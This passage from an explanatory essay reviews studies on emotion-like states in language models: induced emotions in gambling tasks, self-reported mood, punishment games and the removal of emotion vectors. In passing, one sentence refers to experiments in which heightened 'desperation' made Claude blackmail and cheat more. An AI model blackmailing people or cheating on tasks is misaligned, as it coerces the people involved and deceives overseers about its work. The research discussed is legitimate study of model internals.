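Researchers can also induce an emotion in a model and see how it then makes decisions. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with the Iowa Gambling Task. They had models describe an imagined scene that would make them angry, anxious, sad or happy. The models were not to name the emotion, and their description stayed in the conversation during the game. The main experiments used four small models and three ways of keeping track of earlier rounds, with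 18 games for each arrangement.

Most comparisons showed no significant effect of emotion, and there was no consistent effect overall. But when GPT-oss-20b kept written notes on its strategy and began with bad choices, anger made it recover less well. In a simpler arrangement, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Settling earlier or later did not reliably make the next choices better or worse. With so many combinations of model and arrangement, some differences will appear by chance, so the lack of an overall effect deserves more weight.

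*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger effects, with its main results coming from one small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers either told the model to simulate an emotion or added an emotion vector to its activity. A typical question offered a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average, so an agent that maximises its average winnings will take it. With no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option with the higher average. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When the researchers added a fear vector instead, it gambled less than it did without one, but still gambled more when the average winnings were higher, as a frightened person might.

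Tak and colleagues call this the difference between "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking". With the prompt, the model reasons that it is supposed to be frightened and that frightened people avoid gambles. An actor could do the same without feeling fear. The vector is better evidence of an emotion-like process, though its effects were smaller and less reliable.

Prompts and emotion vectors sometimes had opposite effects. A sad prompt made the model more reluctant to bet on unknown odds, while a sadness vector made it less reluctant, which is also how sadness affects people. The vectors did not always match human behaviour, though. Anger makes people less generous to welfare recipients, but an anger vector made the model more generous.

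The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differ. The card game has repeated wins and losses that can correct a choice distorted by anger, while a single gamble gives no chance for correction. The studies also induced emotions differently, and an instruction to be afraid is much more direct than a scene left in the conversation.

Emotion also affects some models more than others. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), positive emotions shifted the moral judgements of Llama-3.1-8B nearly eight times as much, on average, as those of the more capable GPT-5.1.

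Qwen3-4B came closest to maximising its average winnings in the neutral condition, where the researchers induced no emotion. Inducing emotions made its preferences slightly less consistent. But the model may have had emotion-like states of its own even in the neutral condition.

### Emotions that models report

Some researchers have therefore asked models how they feel during a task. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices between a guaranteed result and a gamble, and rated its happiness from 0 to 100 after every two or three choices. The researchers compared the models with 747 people who had played the original version of the game.

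Models and people both reported more happiness after gains than after losses. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but possible losses deterred it less. All four models reported a higher baseline mood than people did.

The researchers also estimated how quickly earlier results stop affecting happiness:

weight of a result from k rounds ago = γᵏ

A result from three rounds ago has 12.5% of the weight of the latest one if γ is 0.5, and 73% if γ is 0.9. The estimate of γ rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and again to GPT-4o, which means past results affected the newer models' ratings for longer. The estimates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were higher than the estimate for people.

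This need not conflict with Anthropic's failure to find a lasting emotional state in Claude. A model that can still see the earlier results can calculate a slowly changing rating from them without having a slowly changing mood, as a bookkeeper could from a list of wins and losses. The ratings also don't show that reported happiness affected any choice.

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for that link using a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can cut the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a number of points, from 0 to 9, that is set for each round. The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. After seeing each division, they rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was.

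Observers punished an unfair division more often when they said they felt worse about it. After allowing for the price of punishing, the correlation between reported pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. The models were stricter than people, often punishing even a split of 16 to 14, and the price generally affected their decisions less.

In a further experiment, the researchers left out the emotion questions, and both people and models punished less. The researchers concluded that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions. But asking observers how they feel about a division also suggests to them that something may be wrong with it. As a control, the researchers had some people solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid instead of rating their emotions, and these people punished less. This shows that using the grid did not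 cause the increase in punishment, but the suggestion could still have caused it, and the researchers did not run this control on models.

The prompt for each simulated participant also included a human participant's age, gender and psychological traits, so the emotion ratings may have been predictions of how that person would feel. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the cause, a model can still punish when nobody asks about its feelings, though it does so less often.

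### Representing, being influenced and needing

A language model could represent an emotion without that emotion influencing its choices. The emotion could also influence its choices without being necessary for the task, just as background music can affect how long people stay in a shop even though they can shop in silence.

There is strong evidence that models represent emotions, and good evidence from the steering experiments that these representations can influence what models do, although the researchers often made the representations stronger or weaker than normal. There is much weaker evidence that models need them. In the experiments on blackmail and cheating, more desperation made Claude behave worse, and in the simple gambles, fear made Qwen3-4B earn less on average.

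People who doubt that intelligence needs emotion therefore can't assume that a language model succeeds without it. But the presence of the vectors doesn't prove that the model would fail without them. To settle the matter, someone has to remove the vectors and test whether the model can still do the tasks.

### Removing the vectors

Weakening a vector by a fixed amount is not the same as removing it, because this may leave some of the pattern behind or push the model towards the opposite pattern. To remove it, a researcher measures how much of the pattern is present at each moment and subtracts exactly that:

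activity after removal = activity − (activity · u) × u

Here u is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The "desperate" vector in the earlier example, (3, 4), has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's activity is (10, 5), the amount of the pattern present is 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10. Removing the pattern means subtracting 10 × u, which is (6, 8). This leaves (4, −3), which contains none of the pattern, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

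A decisive experiment would remove all the known emotion vectors while a model chose between near-equal dates, played the card game, dealt with emergencies and bargained. It would also test arithmetic and grammar, to check that the model's other abilities were intact. Any large disturbance can harm a model, so the researchers would need to compare the results with the effect of removing equally large vectors for unrelated concepts, such as food or weather.

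Tasks that involve other people need extra care because the same vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters. Removing the "angry" vector might leave a negotiator unable to predict when the other side will lose its temper. The model would then do badly because it lacked knowledge about anger, even if the task didn't require it to be angry. Claude has separate patterns for the emotions of the present speaker and the other party, so researchers might avoid this problem by removing only the present speaker's emotions, and only while the model is writing its own words.

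Two studies from 2026 carried out parts of this experiment. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the vectors for eight emotions from two small Qwen models that were classifying 600 tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models. Removing a similar number of random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it also disturbed the models much less. When they removed only enough of the emotion vectors to match that smaller disturbance, accuracy fell further than with random directions, by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. With sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, which were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

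Telling positive tweets from negative ones is close to recognising emotion, yet the models still got 78% right with the eight vectors fully removed, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the models had other ways to do the task, or the vectors did not capture all of the emotional information.

Xing and colleagues removed the vectors for six emotions from models that were recognising emotions in pictures. Performance fell substantially more than when they removed the same number of random directions. The vectors also seem fairly specific to emotion. In one model, adding them changed the emotion it identified in 47% of photographs on average, but the gender it identified in only 2%.

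Both removal tests used tasks about emotion. A model that loses part of its representation of anger would be expected to recognise anger less well. It would be much more surprising if the model could no longer choose between two dates for an appointment, but neither test included a task like that.

If someone ran the full experiment and the model failed, the result would show only that this model, as trained, depended on its emotion vectors. Evidence from brain injuries has the same limitation, but researchers can retrain a model with the vectors blocked, which they can't do with a patient. If the model recovered its abilities, it might have found a substitute for emotion, or it might have rebuilt the same emotions elsewhere in its activity. The researchers would have to search for emotion vectors again to find out which had happened.
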